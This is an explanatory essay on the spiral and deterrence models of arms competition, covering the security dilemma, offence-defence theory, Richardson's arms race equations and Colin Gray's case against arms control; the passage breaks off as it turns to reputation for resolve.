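# The spiral model, the deterrence model and whether arms control can cause détente

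## Two explanations of why rivals arm

States that regard each other as enemies sometimes agree to limit their weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did several times during the Cold War. Scholars of international politics disagree about how such limits affect the rivals' relationship. Some hold that the limits make the rivals less hostile because each has less to fear from the other. Others hold that the rivals could agree only because their hostility had already fallen for some other reason, so the treaty does little to cause the improvement.

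The disagreement goes back at least to the 1950s. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the political scientist Robert Jervis recalled that most people then concerned with disarmament believed either that it had to wait for a general reduction of conflict between the superpowers or, more commonly, that it would improve their political relations. Jervis was writing as the Cold War ended, and events seemed to him to favour the view that political change had to come first. Enormous obstacles to arms control under Leonid Brezhnev vanished once Mikhail Gorbachev began to change the Soviet system from within. One case cannot settle the matter, though, and Jervis's work since the 1970s suggests first asking why the two rivals armed. He distinguished two answers, which scholars now call the spiral model and the deterrence model.

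### The terms

No authority protects states from one another, so each has to see to its own safety, and much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted it with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals. Britain, by contrast, needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet of that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain. Grey thought Germany ran no corresponding risk, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to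 Berlin". But the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could seize their colonies and trade.

A security seeker is a state that would settle for keeping what it has if it could be safe. An expansionist state wants gains for reasons other than safety and will run risks to get them. A security seeker may expand too, so conquest alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further away from India. Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, preferred the terms "greedy" and "not-greedy" because "expansionist" is commonly used for both motives, while "status quo power" suggests a contentment that a frightened state may not feel. An expansionist state, as defined here, is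 what Glaser calls a greedy state.

Restraint means forgoing or limiting a military or strategic capability, either alone or under an agreement. Arms control is agreed or reciprocated restraint, in which both sides observe limits on their weapons or on how they deploy and use them. Détente is a lasting fall in tension and perceived hostility between rivals, which can happen while their disputes remain open. If they then settle or shelve those disputes, they have reached a rapprochement.

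### The two models

In the spiral model, both rivals mainly want security. One builds weapons to protect itself, the other sees this as preparation for an attack and builds its own, and the first takes that response as proof of ill will. Both sides end up more heavily armed and more hostile, and states that could have compromised become enemies. The security dilemma explains the rational part of this process. As Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, competition can strain relations even between states that seek only safety. Misunderstanding makes the spiral worse because, in Jervis's account, each side fails to see how its own behaviour looks to the other and so mistakes the other's fear for aggression.

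In the deterrence model, an expansionist state causes the conflict. It arms because it wants territory or dominance that other states will not give up willingly, and they arm to stop it. War comes when its opponents look weak. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) described the main danger as an aggressor underestimating its opponents' resolve, which they may encourage by proposing compromises that the aggressor takes as evidence of weakness. In this model, hostility comes from the expansionist state's aims, which limits on weapons do not change.

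The name "deterrence model" misleads many readers. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on American foreign policy, Jervis spoke only of "deterrence", and others added the word "model". Glaser, who used the longer label, warned against confusing it with deterrence theory in general. The general theory does not specify how expansionist the adversary is or how it will interpret a concession, whereas the deterrence model assumes a highly expansionist adversary that takes concessions for weakness. A person can therefore believe that threats of retaliation prevent wars, and even favour a large arsenal for that purpose, without accepting the deterrence model's assumptions about the rival.

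### Where the distinction came from

Two writers independently developed the spiral explanation around 1950. One of them, the political scientist John Herz, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that when groups live side by side without being united under a higher authority, each must worry about being attacked and dominated by the others. Each gathers power to escape the power of others, who then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. This starts a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation." Herz thought this had been happening since the dawn of history and that the nuclear rivalry of his own day was only its extreme form.

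The British historian Herbert Butterfield came to a similar idea by asking how wars look long after the fighting. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while later historians often find that both sides were partly in the right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. He did not suppose that either side was innocent, but he thought ordinary greed and wilfulness were enough to make some situations unmanageable, even when no nation was especially criminal. *Can the security dilemma explain actual conflicts?* (Chisem, 2012) quotes his account of the mental error involved, from *History and Human Relations* (1951). You know that you mean your rival no harm, but you cannot properly keep in mind that he has no such assurance, because he cannot see inside your head.

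According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz attributes conflict to the structure that fear creates between groups, while Butterfield attributes it to people's inability to grasp that others could fear them despite their peaceful intentions. Jervis's spiral model draws on both explanations. Herz did not apply his idea to every case. Chisem reports that he excluded Nazi Germany, because its policies went beyond anything security required and so left its neighbours with no real dilemma about how to interpret them.

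The deterrence model came out of the Cold War. Glaser traces it to the "second wave" of deterrence theory, which was largely concerned with making threats credible in the nuclear age. Jervis compared the two models in 1976, in "Deterrence, the Spiral Model, and Intentions of the Adversary", the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He thought that people who quarrel over the models disagree mostly about what a particular state wants, and much less about how states in general behave. At the time the state in question was the Soviet Union, and Jervis did not find it an easy case. In *Psychology and Security*, a look back at his own career, he admitted that he had given different answers over the years on whether the drive for security explained the Cold War.

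### 1914 and the appeasement of Hitler

The spiral model is usually illustrated by the First World War and the deterrence model by the Second. In the usual account, threats and counter-threats made the European powers insecure before 1914 and led to a war that better understanding could have avoided, whereas British conciliation of Hitler, which took full account of Germany's supposed security needs, led to the Second World War. In the mid-1930s the British government did not know which model applied. As Booth and Wheeler describe the choice, ministers unsure of the new regime's motives could confront German rearmament and perhaps provoke a nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already inflamed, or they could accept it and risk letting Germany gain a lead in an arms race.

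Jervis used the two world wars as names for the models, but warned that neither war closely fits its own. Hitler did misjudge his opponents, as the deterrence model requires, and in the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. But Jervis thought war would have come anyway, because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions needed for peace. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, while the military balance favoured them. The opponents of appeasement were therefore right about Hitler's aims but wrong to suppose, as the deterrence model does, that firmness could stop him without a war.

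The outbreak of war in 1914 is a doubtful example of the spiral model, because the powers may have judged one another's intentions fairly well. Two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, debated Germany's aims in a famous exchange of memoranda, and Jervis doubted that anyone could yet say whether the view that guided British policy was correct. German leaders believed that their position would worsen with time, and he thought they would probably have gone to war even if they had known that Britain would join France and Russia. Misperception still mattered, since he argued that the governments would have made concessions if they had foreseen four years of slaughter. But their mistake was about how long and destructive the war would be, while the spiral model concerns mistakes about the other side's hostility.

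Glaser pointed out that Germany could have wanted expansion, and even provoked the war on purpose, because it feared for its own safety. Evidence of German ambition therefore does not refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war, which is much harder than showing that the interest existed.

A visible exchange of threats does not prove the spiral model right either. Tension between the United States and Japan rose steadily through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis thought this escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, though from outside it looks like a spiral. In his view, Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States was willing to fight to stop Japan from succeeding. Historians have had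 the same argument about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that France and Britain blundered from a trivial dispute into a war nobody wanted, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start.

### What arms control might change

If rising hostility can have either cause, so can falling hostility, and a treaty signed during a thaw is therefore weak evidence that treaties cause thaws. Arms control might have three distinct effects.

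Arms control might reduce the number of weapons, or keep it lower than it would otherwise have been. The money saved can be reason enough to pursue it. The American strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis cites with some sympathy, thought a Soviet–American war so unlikely that arms control should concentrate on saving money.

Arms control might also lower the risk of war between states that remain enemies. This was the main aim of the theorists who founded modern arms control around 1960, including Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They started from the premise that even potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. The danger of such a war depends on the kinds of weapons each side has as well as the number.

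The remaining possibility is that arms control makes the rivals less hostile, which would amount to causing détente. The other two possibilities do not guarantee this. Jervis notes that even in the Second World War, enemies refrained from using poison gas while remaining hostile. Conversely, arms controllers never worried that British forces were vulnerable to an American attack, because the two countries were not hostile to each other. Jervis also observes that the early arms control theorists did not ask whether American military policy was needlessly frightening the Soviet Union and feeding the conflict. He suspects that they had little reason to ask because they shared the prevailing belief in Soviet expansionism.

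The two models disagree mainly about hostility. Someone who accepts the deterrence model will not expect a treaty to change the rival's aims, but can grant that it cuts arsenals and even that it makes accidental war less likely, since two states may stumble into a war neither wants even when one is highly aggressive. The disagreement still matters in practice after the Cold War. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the same distinction to China and Russia: the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state poses the harder problem of the security dilemma.

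The MIT handout states the predictions most plainly, in terms of carrots and sticks. It allows that both or neither may work, but the choice matters most when one helps and the other does harm. In those cases the two models imply opposite policies. Restraint is one kind of carrot and a build-up is one kind of stick, so the models predict the following.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
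| After restraint | The rival feels safer, has less reason to arm, and becomes less hostile. | The rival's aims stay the same. It may take the restraint for weakness and demand more. |
| After a build-up | The rival feels threatened, arms in reply, and becomes more hostile. | The rival sees that expansion would cost too much and holds back, though it still wants the gains. |

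## How arms competition can create hostility

In the spiral model, two security seekers become enemies in several steps, and each one needs its own explanation.

### From one build-up to two enemies

Suppose state A fears an attack and buys weapons to protect itself. State B sees the weapons but cannot easily tell whether A is frightened or planning a war, because most forces that can repel an invasion can also support one. B could wait for better evidence, but if A turns out to be aggressive, B may lose its independence by waiting, so it buys weapons too. Both states have then spent money without becoming safer.

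An arms race becomes hostile when a state makes the mistake that Butterfield described. State A assumes that state B can see A's aims are peaceful, and so concludes that B's new weapons must be for attack. Jervis found this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that a nation which thought the treaty threatened it should remember the biblical saying, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty was strong evidence of aggressive aims.

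Once one state believes that another is hostile, it begins to want things it would not otherwise need, such as new allies or control of the land along its borders. These aims alarm the other state. The MIT handout describes a frightened state widening its aims and becoming more willing to fight for them, while its rival decides that the last punishment was too mild and imposes another. A minor difference can thus grow into a confrontation.

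The stakes can also rise without anyone misjudging anything. As Jervis pointed out in 1988, states that contest an issue stake their influence and reputation on it, so they lose more by retreating later than they would have at the start. American intelligence analysts saw this problem in 1953 when considering how to force an armistice in Korea. They thought China and the Soviet Union would probably make concessions if the alternative was clearly a much wider war. But it would be hard to convince them of this before military action began, and afterwards Communist prestige would be at stake as well.

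### Why A thinks its aims are obvious

The least plausible step in this argument seems to be A's confidence that B understands A's intentions. Governments know that their rivals distrust them, so one might expect them to allow for that distrust. Jervis thought that several ordinary habits of mind keep them from doing so.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs and tend to perceive what they expect. He cited an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the colours reversed. People recognised the normal cards more quickly, and at first sometimes took the odd ones for normal. Evidence about another state's intentions is far more ambiguous than a playing card, so an official who expects hostility will usually be able to find signs of it.

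Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. Nobody can revise a well-supported theory every time a fact fits it badly, and states do try to deceive one another. He observed that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted each Nazi action into their existing views of Hitler, so Churchill was no more open-minded than Chamberlain, even though he was right about Hitler.

Expectation explains the persistence of suspicion better than its origin. In *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of MIT lecture notes based partly on Jervis's work, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera points to attribution error to explain how suspicion begins. States attribute their own aggressive conduct to circumstances and other states' to character. They also exaggerate how much information the two sides share, and so how well they have explained themselves. Finally, they see the other side's behaviour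 as more coordinated than it is, so a blunder or a quarrel between ministries can look like a plan.

A government that reasons this way will also think that the only drawback of building weapons is the expense. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued for building up American arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt. He reasoned that the United States would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste some money if it was not. According to the spiral model, however, the buildup might also make a Soviet Union that had not been aggressive become so.

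Jervis's clearest example is the Korean War. In late 1950 American troops were advancing towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders could explain it only as unremitting hostility to the United States. States seem to recognise fear more easily when another state has caused it. India had understood China's fears in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, the Indian government considered the attack unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible.

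Jervis believed that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but a handful of striking cases cannot establish how often either happens. He admitted that scholars prefer to study conflicts, so they know little about whether peaceful neighbours see each other more accurately. He also named exceptions. Having drawn lessons from their previous wars, the British in the 1930s thought that fear of encirclement explained much of Germany's hostility, and the Israelis before the 1973 war thought that Egypt feared an attack.

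Hostility may also have causes other than psychology. The MIT handout suggests that schoolbooks and patriotic speeches leave out the injuries a nation has done to its neighbours. Because its citizens never learned of these injuries, they take a neighbour's complaints about them as malice.

### Three kinds of spiral

Van Evera thought Jervis had never properly explained what a spiral consists of, and that research had suffered as a result. In *Three Types of Spirals*, he separated spirals by their causes, because a remedy for one type may have no effect on another.

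Some spirals are tragedies in which neither side makes a mistake. A state knows that its defences will threaten its neighbours and that they will probably respond, but it has no other way to protect itself. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) showed formally that a build-up can give a rival good reason for fear even when nobody is biased.

Other spirals begin when a government deliberately threatens or punishes a rival, mistakenly expecting it to give way. The rival becomes more hostile, and the government concludes that it should have been harsher. Such governments assume that states "bandwagon", or side with whoever looks strongest, but states more often "balance" by resisting. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II, the American air force general Curtis LeMay and Japan's wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo. He argues that governments should learn how much more common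 balancing is.

A spiral can also begin when a government misreads its rival's interests and unintentionally injures them, as the United States did by advancing to the Yalu and Russia did before the Crimean War. Wilhelm II also made this mistake, because he did not understand that Britain had a vital interest in preventing any one state from dominating Europe. His earlier mistake was of a different kind, which suggests that a single rivalry can contain more than one. To prevent such misreadings, Van Evera recommends that governments study how their rivals see the world and stop making their own past look better than it was.

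Van Evera prefers to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and to call the tragic ones "security dilemma" conflicts, though he accepts that these are self-reinforcing too. The difference matters for arms control because limiting weapons addresses the cause of a conflict when the weapons themselves are the problem. But leaders who believe that threats work can sign a treaty and go on threatening. Leaders who have misread a rival's interests might discover their error during arms negotiations, but they could discover it just as well in talks about something else.

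Van Evera suggests no remedy for the tragic spiral. Jervis had looked for one in 1978 by asking under what conditions one state's gain in security has to be another's loss.

### Offence, defence and the four worlds

Whether arms competition creates hostility depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis defines attack as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Oceans, mountains and fortifications usually help the defender, while railways and mobile heavy guns have often helped the attacker.

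The offence-defence balance affects an arms race by changing how much each side must spend to offset the other's forces. Suppose a state can offset every dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with fifty cents of defence. If the rival adds $100 million, the state needs only $50 million to restore its safety. If the rival then offsets this on the same terms, it spends $25 million, and the reactions soon die away. But if each dollar of attacking power takes $1.20 to offset, the responses grow to $120 million, then $144 million, and so on. The figures are not Jervis's, but they illustrate his reasoning for why security seekers can probably avoid an arms race when defence is cheap.

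The balance between offence and defence also affects how quickly states become suspicious. When attack has the advantage, governments expect wars to be short and decisive, so they cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is dangerous. They recruit allies in advance, react sharply to foreign military budgets and read ambiguous signs as aggressive. In a crisis they may strike first for fear that the other side will. When defence has the advantage, a frightened state prepares to resist an attack, which does little to alarm other states.

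Jervis's second variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, the basic premise of the security dilemma no longer holds. Security seekers can recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They also get some warning of aggression, since an aggressor must first acquire the means of attack. And they have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on the weapons most useful for attack.

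Many diplomats between the world wars doubted that anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was either "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops. Hitler built fortifications as well as tanks. Jervis conceded that no simple definition would work but thought that comparisons were often possible. A fort can shelter an attacking army, but it cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so a state that relied mainly on forts would pose little threat.

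The naval agreements of 1922 show how a treaty can use this distinction. The United States could not fully protect the Philippines without being able to threaten Japan. Japan therefore accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, while the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines but could not easily have gone further, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no secure bases near Japan. For a time, each side was reasonably secure at home and had little chance of conquering the other.

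Jervis combined his two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. States that want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma remains, but states can often be safe together. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
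| **Observers can tell them apart** | There need be no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Preparations for attack give warning. | Doubly stable. States that want safety have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Mistaken beliefs about weapons can drive a spiral. Jervis argued that Europe's leaders in the early twentieth century behaved as though they lived in the doubly dangerous world, because the quick German victories of 1866 and 1870 had convinced them that attack would succeed. In fact, trenches and machine guns had given defence an enormous advantage. If the leaders had understood this, he argued, they could have lived in the doubly stable world, and in 1914 their armies would have rushed to their own trenches.

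Beliefs can drive competition in nuclear weapons too. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on being able to retaliate after an attack. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's missiles, which gave both sides a reason to match each other. Submarine-launched missiles were poorly suited to attacking other submarines, so in principle each side could ignore how many the other built. But Jervis acknowledged that governments might treat the number of missiles as a measure of resolve, in which case they would keep competing without any military need.

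### Richardson's equations

Jervis remarked that Lewis Fry Richardson's theory of arms races fits the years before 1914 well. Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began to write down the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair of equations that made him famous among students of conflict:

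x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of arms in country A and y the level in country B, while x′ and y′ are the rates at which those levels are changing. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, with k measuring the strength of that reaction. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue: the more arms A has, the more their expense holds back further growth. The constant g is A's grievance against B, which pushes A to arm even if B has no weapons. For country B, l measures the reaction, b the fatigue and h the grievance. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as mutual fear and a and b as "internal brakes". The grievance terms can also be negative, representing goodwill.

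Arms stop changing when x′ and y′ are both zero. After a disturbance, the two countries return to that point if their brakes are stronger than their reactions (ab > kl), and move away from it if their reactions are stronger (kl > ab).

If the two countries are identical, so that l = k, b = a and h = g, and they start with equal arms, both equations reduce to x′ = (k − a)x + g.

In the first case, the brakes are stronger, with k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10. The equation becomes x′ = −0.5x + 10, and both countries settle at 20. If they sign a treaty and cut their arms to 10, but then behave as before, their arms start to rise again at a rate of −5 + 10, or 5. By the time they reach 15, the rate has fallen to 2.5, and they keep rising more and more slowly towards 20. If A alone cuts to 10, B reduces its arms to about 18 in response, but both then return to 20.

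If the reactions are stronger than the brakes and there is some goodwill, with k = 1.2, a = 1 and g = −10, the equation becomes x′ = 0.2x − 10. Arms would stay constant at 50, but only if nothing disturbed them. Above 50 they rise faster and faster without limit, at a rate of 2 when they are at 60 and 4 when they are at 70. Below 50 they fall faster and faster until none are left, at a rate of 2 when they are at 40 and 4 when they are at 30. If both countries cut from 60 to 40, the same strong reactions that drove the race would lead them to disarm.

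A cut reverses the race only if it brings the average of the two countries' arms levels below 50. A joint reduction from 60 to 55 therefore only slows the race. If A cuts alone while B stays at 60, A has to go below 40. Two countries that have come down to 45 restart the race if they rearm to 55.

In this symmetric version of the model, a one-off cut therefore lasts only if reactions are stronger than brakes, there is some underlying goodwill, and the cut takes arms below the threshold. Without goodwill, there is no threshold. With k = 1.2, a = 1 and g = 10, for example, arms rise from every starting point, even zero.

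Where the brakes are stronger, a lasting reduction requires a change in one of the constants. If grievance in the first case falls from 10 to 5, both countries settle at 10 instead of 20 and stay there without a treaty. If their reactions weaken from 0.5 to 0.25 instead, they settle at about 13. Jervis's variables suggest how reactions might weaken, since a state that can defend itself cheaply has less need to react to its neighbour's arms. An agreement on the kinds of weapons each side may have could therefore do more lasting good than one that only reduces their number.

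### What the equations leave out

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But as Smith explains, spending would also grow exponentially if arms industries and their political friends were pushing it up inside each country, even if neither side was reacting to the other. Most surveys of later research find limited evidence that the equations describe real military spending over time. Spending by India and Pakistan appeared to fit the equations better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons.

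Even if Richardson's equations fit the data well, they would not show what caused the hostility, because they do not include intentions. B could react just as strongly whether it fears invasion or is determined to keep its lead so that it can invade. Richardson described the equations as showing what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

Richardson's equations also leave out learning. The constants stay the same however the other side behaves, so ten years of restraint by A would not change B's grievance or fear. Yet the spiral model predicts that restraint will ease a rival's fear, which would mean a change in k or g. The equations can show what would follow from such a change, but not whether restraint would produce it.

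The equations also don't separate arms from hostility. Smith notes that x and y can stand for military spending, numbers of warships or even hostility itself. If they stand for arms, a fall from 60 to 40 may leave the two countries as hostile as before. If they stand for hostility, the model doesn't include the weapons that a treaty would limit.

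## How hostile aims can drive arming

The deterrence model starts from what each country wants, which Richardson's equations leave out. In this model, one country arms because it plans to expand, and its opponents can bring on a war by trying to be conciliatory.

### From the first demand to war

Suppose state B wants territory that state A would ultimately fight to protect. B does not know how much A will concede before fighting, so it begins with a small demand and a threat. A thinks B's grievance is limited, so it grants the demand or delays its own rearmament, and expects B to become friendlier in return.

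B, the aggressor, knows that it wants much more than it has asked for. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, an aggressor usually assumes that the other side knows this too. B therefore doesn't see A's concession as generosity, and concludes that its threat worked. B makes a larger demand, A grants that as well, and this continues until A realises what B wants. A then warns B to go no further, but B remembers the earlier concessions and ignores the warning. When B moves again, A fights.

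The handout attributes the war to a mistake on each side. A wrongly expected concessions to satisfy B. B may have been right that A first gave way out of fear, but it wrongly assumed that A would give way again when more was at stake.

Some concessions are more dangerous than others. If B's claim was legitimate, A may have granted it because it was fair, so B has less reason to infer that A would grant an illegitimate one. B is also less likely to believe that its threats frightened A if B is weak. The handout's clearest warning is against concessions that make further expansion easier, because B can then take what was previously out of reach, even if its opinion of A has not changed. Czechoslovakia, for example, lost its main border fortifications when it gave up the Sudetenland under the Munich agreement of 1938.

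The 1930s are the standard example of this sequence, but scholars disagree about whether the British made the mistake the model attributes to A. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject the usual view that British leaders naively tried to satisfy Hitler's grievances. They point out that a government may also make concessions to gain time to rearm, without expecting goodwill in return. Its rival may still take the concessions for weakness. Fear of bombing also played a part. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), reported that the British overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. They also thought Hitler meant to make their cities his main target, when the German air force existed mostly to support ground troops.

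The evidence for B's mistake is mixed too. Fordham University reproduces a record of Hitler's speech to his commanders on 22 August 1939, in which he recalled the French and British leaders at Munich as "poor worms" who would be "too cowardly to attack". The model predicts exactly this. But several conflicting versions of the speech exist, and according to Consider the Source New York's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* (1947), the Nuremberg tribunal received this one and did not use it because it seemed unreliable. Even in this version, Hitler also made a material calculation that Britain and France would do no more than blockade Germany, which could get raw materials from Russia.

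In Jervis's account, by September 1939 Hitler expected Britain and France to fight but doubted they would keep fighting once Poland fell. Many of Japan's leaders also expected the United States to settle after a limited war. To deter Germany or Japan, their opponents would have had to show in advance that they would keep fighting after early defeats, which is much harder than showing they would start. Jervis also thought defenders misjudge what tempts their rivals. In 1941, Japan expected its position to erode badly if it did nothing. A threat that would stop a state hoping for gains may not stop one that expects to lose heavily by waiting.

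### The assumptions behind the model

The deterrence model assumes an expansionist adversary that takes concessions as a sign of weakness. Glaser identifies three further assumptions that set the model apart from deterrence theory in general: the rivals have few interests in common, the adversary understands that the defender only wants to keep what it has, and the defender's behaviour on one issue strongly affects its credibility on others.

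The assumption that B understands A's peaceful aims matters most for arms control. If B knows that A is peaceful, A can build weapons without frightening B, but it also cannot make B friendlier by giving weapons up, because B has no fear to relieve.

B's weapons are then a result of its aims, and it has little reason to accept limits that would prevent it from expanding. It may hold out for terms that restrict A more than itself, or sign a treaty and then break the terms that become inconvenient. Once the quarrel is over, neither side needs the weapons to use against the other, and limits become easy to agree on.

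### Gray's case against arms control

The strategist Colin Gray drew these conclusions most forcefully. In *House of Cards* (1992), he described an "Arms Control Paradox" in which the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interested they are in limiting their weapons. Gray concluded that arms control was unavailable when it was most needed, and that it had never worked because it never could. He summed up the record of the 1920s and the 1990s with the question, "If peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?"

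Gray (1982) had set out much of the reasoning ten years earlier in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He suspected that "arms race" was mainly a metaphor, and that it had encouraged American officials to think they could manage weapons separately from politics. In his view, political antagonism drove the Soviet–American competition. The Communist Party justified its rule by a doctrine that made the United States an enemy, and American power kept the Soviet Union from controlling Eurasia.

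Gray's main evidence was that the two sides hardly reacted to each other's particular weapons. A major new weapon took about ten years to develop, so planners who wanted to counter one often had no fixed design to work from. The Soviet economy ran on five-year plans and could not easily adjust. Under Brezhnev, Soviet military effort grew by roughly 4 per cent a year, about as fast as the economy, although American effort declined for much of that time. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, observed that Soviet budgets had risen whether American budgets rose or fell.

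Domestic bargaining shaped American programmes as well. The planned force of 200 MX missiles, a large new land-based type, was a compromise between the air force and a senator who opposed a force that could too obviously threaten a first strike. Gray accepted that large changes in American spending would eventually affect Soviet spending, and that Soviet forces would adapt their tactics to specific American weapons. But he found very little reaction between those two levels, where arms controllers expected most of it.

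Gray therefore thought that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s had merely recorded the existing balance of forces. Where a treaty did change something, he thought the Soviet Union had gained by it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped the American Safeguard system, which was meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Soviet planners wanted to be able to destroy American missiles in their silos, and Safeguard would have made that harder. The treaty also ended a competition in which the Soviet Union was almost a decade behind.

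Dodge (2026) updates this case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. She argues that America's adversaries use negotiations to restrain the American weapons that trouble them most, then ignore terms that no longer suit them, while the United States observes even the "spirit" of an agreement. Her examples include Russia's violation and later suspension of New START, a now-expired treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, and China's nuclear build-up, which followed large American reductions after the Cold War. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword and co-founded the institute that published the study, does not expect Washington to give up arms control. He endorses her proposal for an official "Red Team" to challenge its assumptions.

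Dodge's strongest example against the spiral model is from 2002. After the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, it and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced the offensive forces of both. Many people had expected Russia to respond to the withdrawal by building more missiles. However, Russia was still recovering from an economic collapse, which gave it another reason not to build them.

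Her other examples show that American restraint failed to prevent build-ups, but not that it encouraged them, as the deterrence model would predict if a rival took restraint for weakness. The 1970s, when Soviet warheads multiplied, were not a clear test of restraint because the United States was then fitting several warheads to each of its missiles. Glaser notes that the Soviet Union saw this as an increased threat.

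### Whether hostility is independent of arms

Gray's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. If Soviet factories were slow to react to American weapons, that is evidence of how the Soviet Union planned its economy, but very weak evidence of what it wanted. A frightened government with five-year plans would also have been slow to react. Gray acknowledged that there was almost no direct evidence of the motives behind individual Soviet programmes, so he and his opponents usually had to infer them from the weapons. The exception he made for large changes in spending would also be enough to sustain a slow spiral.

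Gray himself described the Soviet Union as quite fearful. He called it the insecure ruler of an empire, unable to feel safe at home without controlling Eastern Europe, or in Eastern Europe without some control over Western Europe. This resembles Balfour's complaint about the gateways of India. Such a state may be as hard to satisfy as one that simply wants its neighbours' land, so Gray could have remained pessimistic. But he would then have had to explain why changes in the forces facing the Soviet Union could not make it feel safer.

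Ambition and fear can also reinforce each other. Glaser suggests that a greedy state may exaggerate the danger it faces because it does not realise that its own behaviour provoked the alliances against it. Its rivals' weapons could then make it more hostile, even though its own greed started the conflict.

The record of treaties does not show whether Gray is right that arms control cannot improve relations. He points out that states sign treaties when they are getting on better. This would happen if better relations led to treaties and not the reverse, as his argument requires, but also if treaties improved relations, or if something else, such as a new leader or a shortage of money, caused both. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know which changed first and how relations would have developed without the treaty.

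Even if hostility makes agreement harder, arms control may still be useful to moderately hostile rivals. Suppose that hostility runs from 0 to 1, that the benefit of a treaty equals the level of hostility, and that the chance of getting one is 1 minus that level. Friends at 0 would gain nothing from a treaty and bitter enemies at 1 would never sign one, so the expected benefit is zero at both extremes. At 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, compared with 0.09 at either 0.1 or 0.9. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a general tendency for hostile states to avoid treaties does not establish Gray's paradox. The paradox holds only if the chance of a treaty disappears before the rivals become hostile enough to need one.

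In 1982 Gray also forecast that there could be no peaceful settlement with the Soviet state, and that the competition would continue until the country underwent revolutionary change or the two sides fought. He was right that domestic change would matter. But he had also called the Soviet Union irrevocably committed to struggle by its basic character, and in 1987 Gorbachev, the leader of its Communist Party, signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. Gorbachev's reforms may already have amounted to a revolution, but if any change that leads to a settlement counts as revolutionary, no settlement could have proved the forecast wrong.

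### Whether backing down invites another challenge

The deterrence model also depends on B concluding from one concession that A will make another. Political scientists study this inference as a question of A's reputation for resolve, meaning what other states believe about A's willingness to risk war for its aims.

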